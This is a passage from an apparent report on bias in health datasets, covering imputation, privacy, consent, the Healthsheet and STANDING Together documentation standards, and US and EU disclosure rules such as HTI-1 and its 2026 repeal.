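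Filling in missing values with the overall average keeps every patient in the dataset but makes the minority look more like the majority. Suppose average blood pressure is 130 in the majority and 140 in the minority, and the reading is missing for 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The average of the recorded readings is about 131, because most come from the majority. After a developer fills every gap with that number, the minority's average falls to about 136, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to about 6. Using each group's average would avoid this, but it assumes that patients without a reading resemble those with one.

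Developers who work with written notes, surveys or online posts may keep only the English text. The filter on tweets described earlier removed about 8% of them, but in a clinic where many patients answer questionnaires in Spanish, a similar filter could remove most of a group. If the dataset doesn't record the language of the deleted text, later users can't tell who is missing. Language models now handle many languages, so developers have less technical reason to use such a filter than before.

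These cases partly support the view that developers' choices cause the harm. A rule that deletes incomplete records applies equally to every patient, and it removes a larger share of the minority's records only because those records already had more gaps. But the developer chose the rule and can easily restore the deleted records if someone kept the original file, which is impossible when the data was never collected.

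### Protecting patients can hide small groups

Curators sometimes merge or delete records for a good reason, to stop anyone from recognising a patient. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* explains that the risk of recognition depends on how many people share the same details. If someone knows a neighbour's age, sex, ethnicity and county, and 500 people in the dataset match, a guess at the neighbour's record has a 0.2% chance of being right. If four people match, the chance is 25%. Members of small groups therefore need the most protection, and removing or blurring details loses the most information about those groups. The CDC's rule on withholding small numbers of deaths has this effect on data about maternal deaths.

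Adding random noise to published counts can also bias them if an agency then replaces negative counts with zero. Suppose a county has two residents from some group, and the noise adds or subtracts five with equal probability. The published count is then 7 or −3, which averages to the correct figure of 2. Replacing −3 with zero raises the average to 3.5. The US Census Bureau made adjustments of this general kind to its privacy-protected data, and *Equitable differential privacy* reports that this raised the risk of biases that were hard to correct.

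In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) argue that restricting the sharing of anonymised health data would do more harm than good. In their view, stricter rules raise the cost of contributing data, which rich countries can afford more easily than poor ones. Datasets and the models trained on them would then represent poor countries even less than they do now.

Anonymisation is imperfect. In one experiment, neural networks could tell whether two X-rays in ChestX-ray14 came from the same patient, even if they were taken years apart. To identify the patient, an attacker would also need another X-ray of them with a name or other private information attached. A search of five years of coverage in more than 10,000 American publications found 186 stories about re-identification. Only 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those involved health data. Thefts of identifiable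 records from hospital servers are far more common than re-identification.

This is reasonable evidence that re-identification from open health data was rare up to 2021, but someone who re-identifies patients for gain has little reason to publicise it. AI has also improved much since then, which probably makes it easier to link scattered records. The other half of the argument is weaker, because Seastedt and colleagues acknowledge that no data directly show that privacy rules exclude developing countries. Sharing data also doesn't guarantee diversity, since the datasets examined in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* under-represented Africa and Oceania.

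There are options between open release and secrecy. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* finds broad agreement that individual patient data are valuable, but also that curators should consider possible harm before making them freely available. One option is to require researchers to sign an agreement before using the data, as they must for MIMIC. Another is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's internal numbers. Seastedt and colleagues think this could make bias harder to detect, because no one sees all the patients' records together.

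### Who decides how the data are used

Privacy rules limit who can identify a patient, but they don't give patients a say in how their data are used. In a study cited by Seastedt and colleagues, most hospital patients were comfortable sharing their information with their own hospital but not with companies. Many wanted to consent to each study separately, and 70% wanted to receive the results.

Asking for consent can make a dataset less representative. If 90% of a majority and 60% of a minority agree to take part, a minority that made up 10% of patients will make up 6.9% of the dataset. Deleting incomplete records can reduce a group's share in the same way. But asking for consent could improve the data in the long run if it makes patients more willing to seek care. People who don't trust an institution may avoid it, as some Hispanic families in California seem to have done when hospitals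 had to verify citizenship.

Individual consent doesn't cover harms to a group. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the findings about its origins conflicted with the tribe's own account. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university settled and returned the remaining samples. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented this harm, because the findings concerned the whole tribe.

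Advocates of Indigenous data governance argue that a people should have authority over data about its members, including the right to refuse particular uses. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A tribal review board might, for example, approve a diabetes model but reject an ancestry study that used the same records. Seastedt and colleagues, who favour wide sharing, also want Indigenous people and other marginalised groups to help design the bodies that govern health data.

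Community control can reduce the amount of data available, and a community's board may reject a study that some members want to join. If a community refuses, developers may be unable to test their model on its members, and a hospital that treats those members shouldn't assume that the model works for them.

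## The Healthsheet: a questionnaire meant to expose unequal data

Developers and review boards can judge a dataset only if someone has written down where it came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a standard set of questions that its creators answer in writing. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet describing each component. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what others should and shouldn't use it for. Gebru and colleagues reasoned that a model is unlikely to work well in a setting that doesn't match its training data, so developers need to know what those data are like. The final version, from December 2021, has 56 questions in seven sections, according to *Dataset documentation for responsible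 AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Filling in a datasheet can reveal faults that nobody knew about. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies have used to train language models. When two researchers wrote a datasheet for it years later, they found several thousand duplicate books and a strong skew towards certain genres. They found these faults because they examined the data to answer the questions, and someone answering from memory would probably have missed them.

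### Adapting the datasheet to patients

The general datasheet fits health data poorly in some ways. For example, it has no place to record that a patient can have several hospital stays, each of which can produce several scans. Rostamzadeh and colleagues drafted a health version from the research literature and discussed it with 21 experts, in interviews lasting 30 minutes to three hours. Seven of the experts had clinical expertise and six did research on machine learning for health. The list of interviewees includes no patient representatives, and the team acknowledges that involving patients could greatly improve the form.

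The team also tried the questions on three public datasets. MIMIC-III contains the intensive care records from Boston. The other two cover multiple sclerosis, with MSOAC containing data from clinical trials and Floodlight containing the results of tests people take on their smartphones. For each dataset, the researchers first answered the general datasheet's questions to see what was missing, and later answered the finished questionnaire. They published it in June 2022 as the Healthsheet, with 83 questions in 11 sections. The table paraphrases some of the questions the Healthsheet adds or expands.

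| Subject | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Versions | Which version does this form describe? Did the curators remove any patients or fields since the last one, and why? |
| Inclusion and accessibility | Who could take part, and how did the curators recruit them? Which languages did the staff or the app use? Could someone with impaired movement take part? |
| Demographic categories | Did patients report their own race and gender, or did someone else record them? Can patients correct the entry later? |
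| Devices | Which model of scanner or smartphone produced the data? |
| Labels | Does the label come from a gold standard, such as a biopsy, or is it a proxy? Which definition of the disease did the curators use? How often did the people assigning labels disagree? |
| Confounders | Did one site record the women and another the men? Did healthy and ill patients use different devices? |

The accessibility questions came partly from the work on Floodlight. Multiple sclerosis can cause tremors and poor eyesight, which make a smartphone test hard to take. The people with the most severe symptoms may therefore be missing from the data, and a developer who saw only the number of participants would have no reason to suspect it.

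Answers to the questions on confounders could reveal shortcuts a model might learn. For example, if a clinic used one camera for healthy people and another for ill ones, the model might learn to tell the cameras apart. A developer who knew this could test the model on images from a third camera before relying on it.

One labelling question is what proportion of the data has gold-standard labels. The answer would show if many patients had never been tested. But in the earlier invented example, the proportion would be 30% for both groups, so it wouldn't show that doctors had missed more ill people in one of them.

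The first draft included a question about the demographics of the team behind the dataset, on the theory that who does the research affects which diseases attract money and attention. Most interviewees wanted to keep the question, but four thought that other matters were more important, such as who is in the data, how people assigned the labels and what expertise the team had. Two of those four wanted to remove or change the question.

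One critic argued that a team's background might explain why it built a dataset on cystic fibrosis instead of sickle cell disease, but would do little to help anyone interpret the data. Another pointed out that the answers would be subjective, since a team of mostly white men from one university might consider itself diverse by the standards of its field. A supporter cited a review of health projects from 2019, which found that the researchers were more diverse when the dataset was public. This finding is a good argument for open data, but it concerns the people who use datasets and doesn't show that curators' backgrounds affect what they collect.

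Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that they settled on two questions about the curators, one on their demographics and one on their background and expertise, but the form in the paper's appendix contains only the second. The form does ask for the age, gender and race of the people who assigned the labels, which is easier to defend because the labellers' judgements become part of the data.

### A completed form for MIMIC-III

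The appendix includes a Healthsheet that the team filled in for MIMIC-III. The team had not created the dataset, so it relied on public sources. These are some of the answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the dataset cover? | 46,520 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, 2001–2012 |
| What share is each sex? | 44.1% female, 55.9% male |
| What share is each racial or ethnic group? | 70.9% White, 9.4% Black, 3.3% Hispanic, 2.3% Asian, 14.0% other |
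| Did patients consent? | No. The project had a waiver because it did not affect care and the data were de-identified |
| What changed over time? | The hospital switched to a new record system in 2008 |
| Which labels come with the data? | None |
| Who recorded patients' race, and how? | Not found |
| Which devices took the measurements? | Not found |
| What languages could staff use with patients? | Not found |
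| Has anyone audited the dataset? | Not found |

A reviewer could work out from this, without opening the dataset, whether it has enough Asian patients to test a model on. If 2.3% of the patients are Asian, there are about 1,070 of them. A developer who holds back a fifth of the records for testing would have about 214 Asian patients and, if 10% of them died, about 21 deaths, which is too few to measure how well a model predicts deaths in Asian patients. The reviewer would also know that a sudden shift in the data around 2008 might come from the change of record system instead of from sicker patients.

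The "other" race category includes more patients than the Black category, and it is unclear from the form whether "other" covers many small groups or people whose race nobody recorded. The form describes the "gender" field as "genotypical sex", but hospitals don't routinely test patients' chromosomes, so the field presumably contains whatever sex the hospital had on file.

The blanks would matter a great deal to someone worried about unequal data. The form names the two computer systems that stored the records but not the bedside sensors that supplied the readings, so a reader can't find out which pulse oximeters the hospital used, even though their error in patients with dark skin varies widely between models. The labelling section is blank because MIMIC-III comes without labels. Each group of researchers creates its own, so those researchers have to document them.

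At least one answer on the form is wrong. Under the question of whether the curators excluded any patients when they prepared the data, the form lists the exclusion criteria of a later study of patients coming off ventilators. That study used MIMIC-IV, the next version of the dataset, and its criteria have nothing to do with how the curators built MIMIC-III. The error supports Rostamzadeh and colleagues' recommendation that a dataset's owners check any form that outsiders fill in.

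How a hospital acquired each piece of data was among the hardest facts to trace. The team couldn't establish this for some fields even in MIMIC-III, one of the better documented datasets it examined. It had to piece the answers together from official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. For Floodlight, it could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for the data. The curators could probably have filled some of these gaps in a few minutes. Other gaps may be permanent, because nobody may remember whether a clerk in 2003 asked patients their race or guessed it.

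After a Healthsheet is filled out, someone has to keep it accurate. Other researchers have published processed versions of MIMIC-III, and one of them, MIMIC-Extract, is now widely used. Rostamzadeh and colleagues don't expect the original curators to document every version, but hope that the people who make them will. A Healthsheet also can't show later changes that nobody logs, as happened with the renamed columns in federal datasets.

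### The STANDING Together recommendations

A single research team at Google created the Healthsheet. In 2021, a larger group began STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), a programme that tried to establish what health researchers in general would accept. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's first steps, a review of existing guidance and a survey of experts. The team found 17 relevant records among the 10,646 produced by database searches, and another 13 through reference lists and conference proceedings. The experts generally favoured guidelines but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

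Alderman and colleagues then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in between. The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. A third, with 71, considered a single late addition. The organisers would drop a proposal only if at least 75% of participants voted against it, and none met that threshold. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England, where a proposal needed 70% support to be kept. They removed three items and added one, which left 29.

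The group published the result in December 2024 and reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The 58 include countries where someone only read a draft on the project's website. People from 25 countries took part in the Delphi study, which is still an unusually broad range for a document of this kind.

Eighteen of the items are for dataset curators. Six cover basic facts such as the dataset's purpose, origin and changes over time, and three cover the groups in the data. Another six cover possible sources of bias, including missing data, measuring devices and labels. The last three cover ethics, public involvement and any earlier assessments of bias. The items are often more specific than the Healthsheet's questions. For example, curators should report what share of patients appear as "unknown" or "other" and explain why, which would cover the 14% of patients in MIMIC-III.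 They should also highlight labels at high risk of bias. The explanatory text gives health costs, when used to estimate health needs, as an example of a proxy.

The other 11 items are for data users. Before testing a model, they should identify groups that might get worse results from it or be harmed by it, by reading earlier research, consulting patients and clinicians, or examining the data. They should then report the model's performance in each group, with a margin of error, and compare it with the model's overall performance. Finally, they should look for problems in groups they hadn't identified. For example, the developers of a new kidney model might identify women in advance because an earlier model did worse for them, then discover that their own model also does badly for patients over 80.

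Planned tests are kept separate from the search because testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a model works equally well for everyone, and its developers compare 20 groups using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A gap in a group that the developers named beforehand is therefore stronger evidence than a gap of the same size found in a search. The developers should try to confirm any gap found in a search on new patients.

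The recommendations don't set a maximum acceptable gap in performance between groups. A company could report that its model misses twice as many cases in women as in men and still follow the recommendations. They also don't endorse statistical methods for making a model fairer, because research on those methods is unsettled, but developers who use such methods are supposed to report them. If there are no data on a group, developers only have to explain that they couldn't test the model on that group.

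Compliance is voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires it. In *Data Fit for Health Equity*, Laws and Cockburn (2025) note that medical device regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, as has the UK's Medical Research Council. They also write that adoption still needs work, that full compliance may be expensive for health systems, and that tools to help are lacking. This is a fairly candid assessment, since Laws helped write the recommendations.

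### How few health datasets have a form

In May 2026, Heinke and colleagues published the most thorough study of these forms so far. They compared the datasheet and the Healthsheet with the Dataset Nutrition Label, the Data Card and a set of documents modelled on software development. The formats word similar questions differently, so the team broke the questions down into simple elements, such as "details about the funding of the dataset". They also broke the STANDING Together recommendations for curators down into 51 elements.

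The Healthsheet covers 29 of the 51 elements (57%), more than any other format. The Data Card covers the fewest, 16. Thirteen elements appear in none of the five formats, including the curators' competing interests, any attempts to reduce bias, and bias that labelling might have introduced. Some mismatch is expected, because the Healthsheet is more than two years older than the final recommendations. The count also depends on judgement. For example, the Healthsheet includes a question about subjective information that could make labels inconsistent, which another team might have counted as covering bias in labelling.

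The team then found 260 completed forms, covering 254 datasets. Of the forms, 176 were datasheets and two were Healthsheets. Only 18 of the 260 described health data. Most researchers who cite the datasheet don't seem to use it. The team could analyse 1,332 articles that cite it, and 64 of them (less than 5%) contained or mentioned a completed datasheet.

The team collected the citing articles in March 2024 and searched the code-sharing site GitHub that September, before the final STANDING Together recommendations came out, so the study can't show whether the recommendations have changed anything. It also couldn't include documents that companies and hospitals keep private, and its citation search covered only journal articles in English. Even so, the conclusion would change only if the true number of public Healthsheets in 2024 were many times higher.

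Poor documentation is a problem outside medicine too. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, where each dataset has a page for a description. In July 2022, only 1,925 of 6,758 datasets had any text on that page. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites more recent work that found such documentation often inconsistent and incomplete.

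Between July and September 2024, Heinke and colleagues also surveyed 29 people who create or use health datasets, each of whom reviewed one or more blank forms. People who use data gave 45 ratings of usefulness, and 37 were "useful" or "very useful", including every rating of the Healthsheet. People who create data were less enthusiastic about preparing the forms, most often rating the task neutral and next most often "difficult".

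The survey is too small to rank the formats, since each got only seven to 11 ratings of usefulness and four to six of difficulty. The team recruited partly through its own contacts and through meetings of a research programme it belongs to, so the participants probably cared more about documentation than most researchers do. They also rated a blank template, and someone who thinks a blank form looks useful might not read a completed one. Some participants complained that the Healthsheet lacked information on ethical approval and consent, although the published form asks about both. They may have wanted more detail or missed the questions in such a long form.

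### Who pays and who benefits

Heinke and colleagues know from experience how much work a Healthsheet takes. Several of them work on AI-READI, a diabetes dataset that the US National Institutes of Health funds as part of a programme to produce data suited to AI. They chose the Healthsheet for its focus on health. Completing it involved more than 15 people and took over two months. They don't report how many hours each person spent. AI-READI combines many types of data, so a simpler dataset should take less time. But the project was also well funded and its members wanted to complete a Healthsheet, and few hospitals have that kind of team.

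The work can still be worthwhile overall. Suppose a Healthsheet takes 500 hours to prepare and saves each later group of researchers 20 hours of searching. The time saved matches the time spent once 25 groups have used the dataset. A dataset as popular as MIMIC-III would easily pass that number, but one used by only three groups would not. This suggests starting with widely shared datasets and using a shorter form for the rest.

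Curators spend the 500 hours, but it is other people who save time. Curators can benefit too. One expert interviewed by Rostamzadeh and colleagues received about ten emails a day asking where to find things in a dataset, and good documentation would reduce those. But several interviewees said that researchers get little credit for creating datasets, let alone for describing them. One suggested that universities count shared datasets when deciding on promotions. Another thought that people would fill in the form only if it was exciting or if others refused to accept data without it. Heinke and colleagues similarly want funders, journals and data repositories to set clear guidelines. Governments can go further and legally require some disclosure.

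Software could reduce the work by calculating each group's share of the data and the proportion of missing values, but it couldn't explain why values are missing if nobody recorded the reason. Practitioners want automation, according to *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, a study of 14 people at one large technology company who answered questions from the datasheet. The participants didn't connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them. They also struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their dataset would need to know, so a curator could complete every field and still leave out the most important fact.

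Some curators may also prefer not to disclose that their dataset is very peculiar, a situation one Healthsheet interviewee imagined. The form relies on curators to describe their own work, and nobody routinely checks the answers.

Alderman and colleagues' partial solution is to treat missing information as a limitation in itself. If users assumed the worst about every blank, curators with good data would have a reason to fill in the form, and the remaining blanks would become more suspicious. This would work best where users have several datasets to choose from. Researchers who need detailed intensive care records have few public options, so they may use a poorly documented dataset anyway. Blanks can also have harmless explanations, as many in the MIMIC-III form did, and assuming the worst about them would not catch false answers.

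### Whether documentation changes what developers do

All 21 experts told Rostamzadeh and colleagues that they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. But what people say they would do is weak evidence, and no experiment appears to have shown that a Healthsheet or any similar form made a medical model more accurate or fairer.

The closest evidence is a small randomised experiment outside medicine. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. All received a sample of 171 photographs that Boyd had deliberately skewed: 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described the data as mostly white and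 male. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked, and Boyd recorded whether they raised an ethical problem without prompting.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet did so, compared with four of the 12 without one. With so few people, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one experiment in five even if datasheets made no difference. There are other signs of an effect, though. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without any encouragement, and four first mentioned an ethical problem while reading it. The only four engineers who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet. Chance alone would produce that split about 4% of the time, but it was one of many comparisons that Boyd could have made.

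All 12 engineers without a datasheet had raised at least one problem by the end of the interview that followed the task. Seven did so during the task or before Boyd asked directly about ethics, and five only after she asked. The only engineer who never mentioned a problem had received a datasheet but hadn't read it. Asking developers what could go wrong might therefore achieve some of the same effect with much less work than answering 83 questions.

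Engineers who noticed a problem also didn't always respond sensibly. One without a datasheet planned to darken the skin in photographs of light-skinned people. Another, who had a datasheet, considered the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features differ too. Nobody built a model, so the experiment can't show whether any of the plans would have worked. It also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to racial bias in a system meant to catch criminals. They might be less likely to notice a skewed table of blood results.

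This experiment would not be hard to run with health data. Researchers could take a dataset, hide a fifth of women's true diagnoses, as in the earlier experiment on chest X-rays, and give it to several teams of developers. Half the teams would also get a Healthsheet stating that the labels for women were unreliable. The researchers would then use the true diagnoses to compare how many cases in women each group's models missed. *Implementing Fairness in Real-World Healthcare Machine Learning through Datasheet for Database* (Murugan, 2024) provides a datasheet for MIMIC-IV that such a test could use. Murugan found that a simple baseline predicted intensive care deaths better than the leading model and treated groups more equally, so developers who use MIMIC evidently have room to improve. But the thesis's abstract reports no test of whether the datasheet helps them do so.

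Disclosure may not be enough. The creators of the large chest X-ray collections disclosed that software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, but researchers still trained models on those labels for years because they had no better ones for hundreds of thousands of images.

A form can also make a flawed dataset look sound. Arora and colleagues describe a dataset in which an ethnic group's share matches the national census, but its members in the dataset are more likely to have been misdiagnosed. A demographic table would look reassuring, but a model trained on the data could still be biased.

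For this reason, the STANDING Together items on testing seem more likely to prevent harm than those on documentation. A test can reveal a performance gap that no curator knew about, and it gives a hospital a number to act on. But developers need curators to record patients' sex and race before they can test a model on women or Black patients, and to document how the labels were made before they can trust the result.

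## Rules that require disclosure of training data

Because few curators fill in forms like the Healthsheet voluntarily, some governments have required disclosure by law. The most detailed example is an American rule, HTI-1, which began to apply to predictive software at the start of 2025. The US government has since decided to undo it.

HTI-1 comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that sets the standards for certifying electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. The rule binds the companies that develop this software, not the hospitals that use it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide that reproduces the legal text, lists 31 December 2024 as the date by which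 developers had to meet the new requirements to keep their software certified as a basic record system.

The rule covers decision-support tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, that use relationships learned from training data. ONC leaves developers to decide whether a product fits this definition and doesn't check individual algorithms. The main duties apply only to tools that a developer supplies as part of its own record software. If a hospital builds its own model, the software must give selected staff a place to enter the same information, but this part of the rule doesn't require anyone to fill it in.

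### The 31 source attributes

A source attribute is a fact about a predictive tool that selected users must be able to look up in plain language. Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation* counts 31 of them in nine categories, up from 14 in ONC's first proposal. Some are simple, such as who paid for the tool and whom it is meant for. The table covers those about data, fairness and testing.

| Subject | What the developer describes | Can the developer mark it "not available"? |
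|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whom the data include and exclude, how well they represent demographic groups, and how relevant they are to the place of use | No |
| Inputs | Whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health assessments | No |
| Fairness in development | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | No |
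| Tests on data from the same source as the training data | Validity and fairness | No |
| Tests on data from elsewhere | Who ran the test, on which patients, and the results for validity and fairness | Yes |
| Tests on the hospital's own data | Validity and fairness | Yes |
| Effects on patients | Any studies of deaths, length of stay or other outcomes | Yes |

Developers must also analyse each tool's risks, including risks to fairness, and take steps to reduce them. The rule sets no limit on how much worse a tool may perform for one group than for another.

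The software must show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users", which in practice means some of a hospital's staff. Patients and outside researchers have no right to see them, and the public can see only a summary of how each developer manages risk.

### What the attributes would have caught

Disclosing the attributes would have done little to expose the racial gap in the care-management score, since buyers could already find out that the score predicted cost. Its developers would also have had to report the score's fairness, but because the rule doesn't define fairness, they could have reported that the score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

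The wording on demographics has another gap, because the description of who is in the data must cover, "at a minimum", the characteristics that the tool uses as inputs. Read literally, this lets a developer who leaves race out of a model also leave it out of the description. The care-management score did not use race, so under that reading its description could have omitted race too.

None of the 31 attributes requires developers to state how they obtained their labels, which devices took the measurements, or which patients doctors chose to test. A developer could therefore complete every attribute without disclosing that a model was trained on overestimated oxygen readings, or on records that count untested patients as healthy. The compulsory fairness test wouldn't help much, because data from the same source have the same errors. Tests at other hospitals are more likely to reveal a problem,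 but a developer may mark those as unavailable. A buyer would still find it useful to know that nobody had tested a tool elsewhere.

The rule works better when a group is simply under-represented in the data. A hospital that treats many women could have seen from a description of the training data that 94% of a kidney model's training patients were men, and asked for a separate test on women before buying the model.

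### The decision to remove them

ONC proposed dropping the attributes in December 2025, less than a year after the duty began. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, identifies four reasons in ONC's proposal:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and there was no public evidence that anyone had ever opened it.
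- The savings and benefits that ONC expected from transparency might not appear.
- Other technology companies in health care had no such duty, so oversight was inconsistent.
- Removing the duty would lower developers' costs and encourage innovation.

Healthcare Dive (2025) quotes ONC as saying that it had no public evidence of better care, such as hospitals dropping untested algorithms or testing a tool on their own patients.

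ONC is right that nobody had shown a benefit, but the lack of public evidence is a weaker argument than it seems. Only selected users could open the attributes, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of what their staff look up. A year is also a short time to plan, run and publish a study.

California's reply mostly offers evidence that hospitals want the information, which doesn't show that they use it. The state's attorney general began an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased, and they generally couldn't see how vendors had modelled the data. Some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this affected bias. The reply also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies.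 About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important.

In its letter, California argues that if clinicians find the attributes hard to use, ONC should improve them. That seems reasonable, since adding a question about labels would have fixed one of the largest gaps. California also mentions a company that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its health AI products. That case supports regulation in general, but it also shows that vendors may give false answers on any form they fill in about themselves.

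Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that a large majority of public comments on this point opposed removal. Some commenters said the real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is probably the best answer to ONC's first reason, because a purchasing committee has time to study a tool that a doctor on a night shift would never look up.

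ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria and revised seven, which made it less sweeping than the proposal (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But ONC kept the plan to drop the attributes. The rule ends the duties to display the attributes, keep them up to date, and manage the risks of each predictive tool (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the attributes cost.

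According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January. As of early December, the HTI-1 duties therefore remain in the regulations for about three more weeks.

ONC's proposal would also drop patient data fields, including sexual orientation, gender identity and pronouns, from the certification requirements, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This could make it even harder to test models on transgender patients.

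### What hospitals can still ask for

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool, with a separate approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A large hospital group can refuse to buy without the information, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power. The end of the federal disclosure duty therefore probably matters most to the hospitals least able to test a tool themselves.

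Nonalgorithmic also cites a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers reversed no approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). That figure came from records of what the software decided and what people decided afterwards, and a description of the training data would not have revealed it. A hospital could keep such records for its own tools.

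### Other American and European rules

In the final rule, ONC argued that other federal rules already deal with unsafe and discriminatory algorithms. One is the non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which binds hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not require them to run any particular test or publish anything.

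A hospital could follow that procedure and miss the care-management score, which didn't use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the score, but the specific duty to look for risky tools would not clearly cover it. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it said it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. Hospitals could get that information from the source attributes.

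The FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many of the tools built into health records. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe the sources of their data, the patients included, how they established the correct answers, and how well the device works in different groups. The third item covers labels, which HTI-1 left out. This guidance, like the draft guidance on oximeters, isn't legally binding. The FDA sees the full application, but the public usually sees only a summary.

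The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, because it requires developers to address bias as well as disclose details of their data. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The training and test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent or reduce them. Their technical documentation, which regulators and assessors can see but the public can't, must explain where the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them.

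As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the start date for these requirements in medical devices, and August 2026 for certain other systems, such as software that triages emergency patients. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start to August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2027 at the latest for the other systems.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises such laws for leaving developers to guess how much checking is enough. For example, the Act doesn't say what share of women would make a kidney dataset "sufficiently representative". Vague wording lets the same law cover a skin classifier and a sepsis alert, but it also creates legal risk for developers who act in good faith. The paper offers a proof of concept for a "data bias profile", a set of measurements of under-representation, biased labels and proxies that could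 accompany a dataset. In its experiments, wrong labels did more damage than missing patients, which suggests that regulators should pay at least as much attention to whether data are "free of errors" as to whether they are "representative".

The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, requires whoever holds health data, such as a hospital or a disease registry, to describe the source, scope and main characteristics of their datasets. National bodies will publish these descriptions in a public catalogue. Datasets collected with public money must also have a quality label that covers completeness, which population the data come from and, where relevant, how representative they are. Most of these duties begin in March 2029. Of the rules in this section, this law is the closest to a compulsory Healthsheet, although the descriptions will be much shorter.

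| Rule | Disclosure | Testing | Repair | Can the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 (until 28 December 2026) | To selected users | Validity and fairness, on the developer's own data | Steps to reduce risks, with no set standard | Only a summary of risk management |
| Section 1557 rule | None | No set test | Reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination | No |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended, to the FDA and users | Recommended, by patient group | No direct duty, but the FDA can refuse a device | A summary |
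| EU AI Act | To regulators and assessors | Checks of the data for bias | Required, with no set standard | Generally no |
| European Health Data Space | Required of those who hold data | Quality checks for labelled datasets | None | Yes, in a catalogue |

None of these rules sets a maximum gap in performance between groups, as the FDA's draft guidance on oximeters does for skin tone.

### How much developers disclose

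The public summaries of FDA-authorised devices contain little information about patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of them, or about 25, included the race or ethnicity of the patients studied. About 82% omitted age, and 99% gave no information on income or other social circumstances.

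These figures describe what the public can read. A manufacturer may have given the FDA more detail in its confidential application, so a blank summary doesn't prove that nobody checked. But a hospital choosing between two devices can usually see only the public version.

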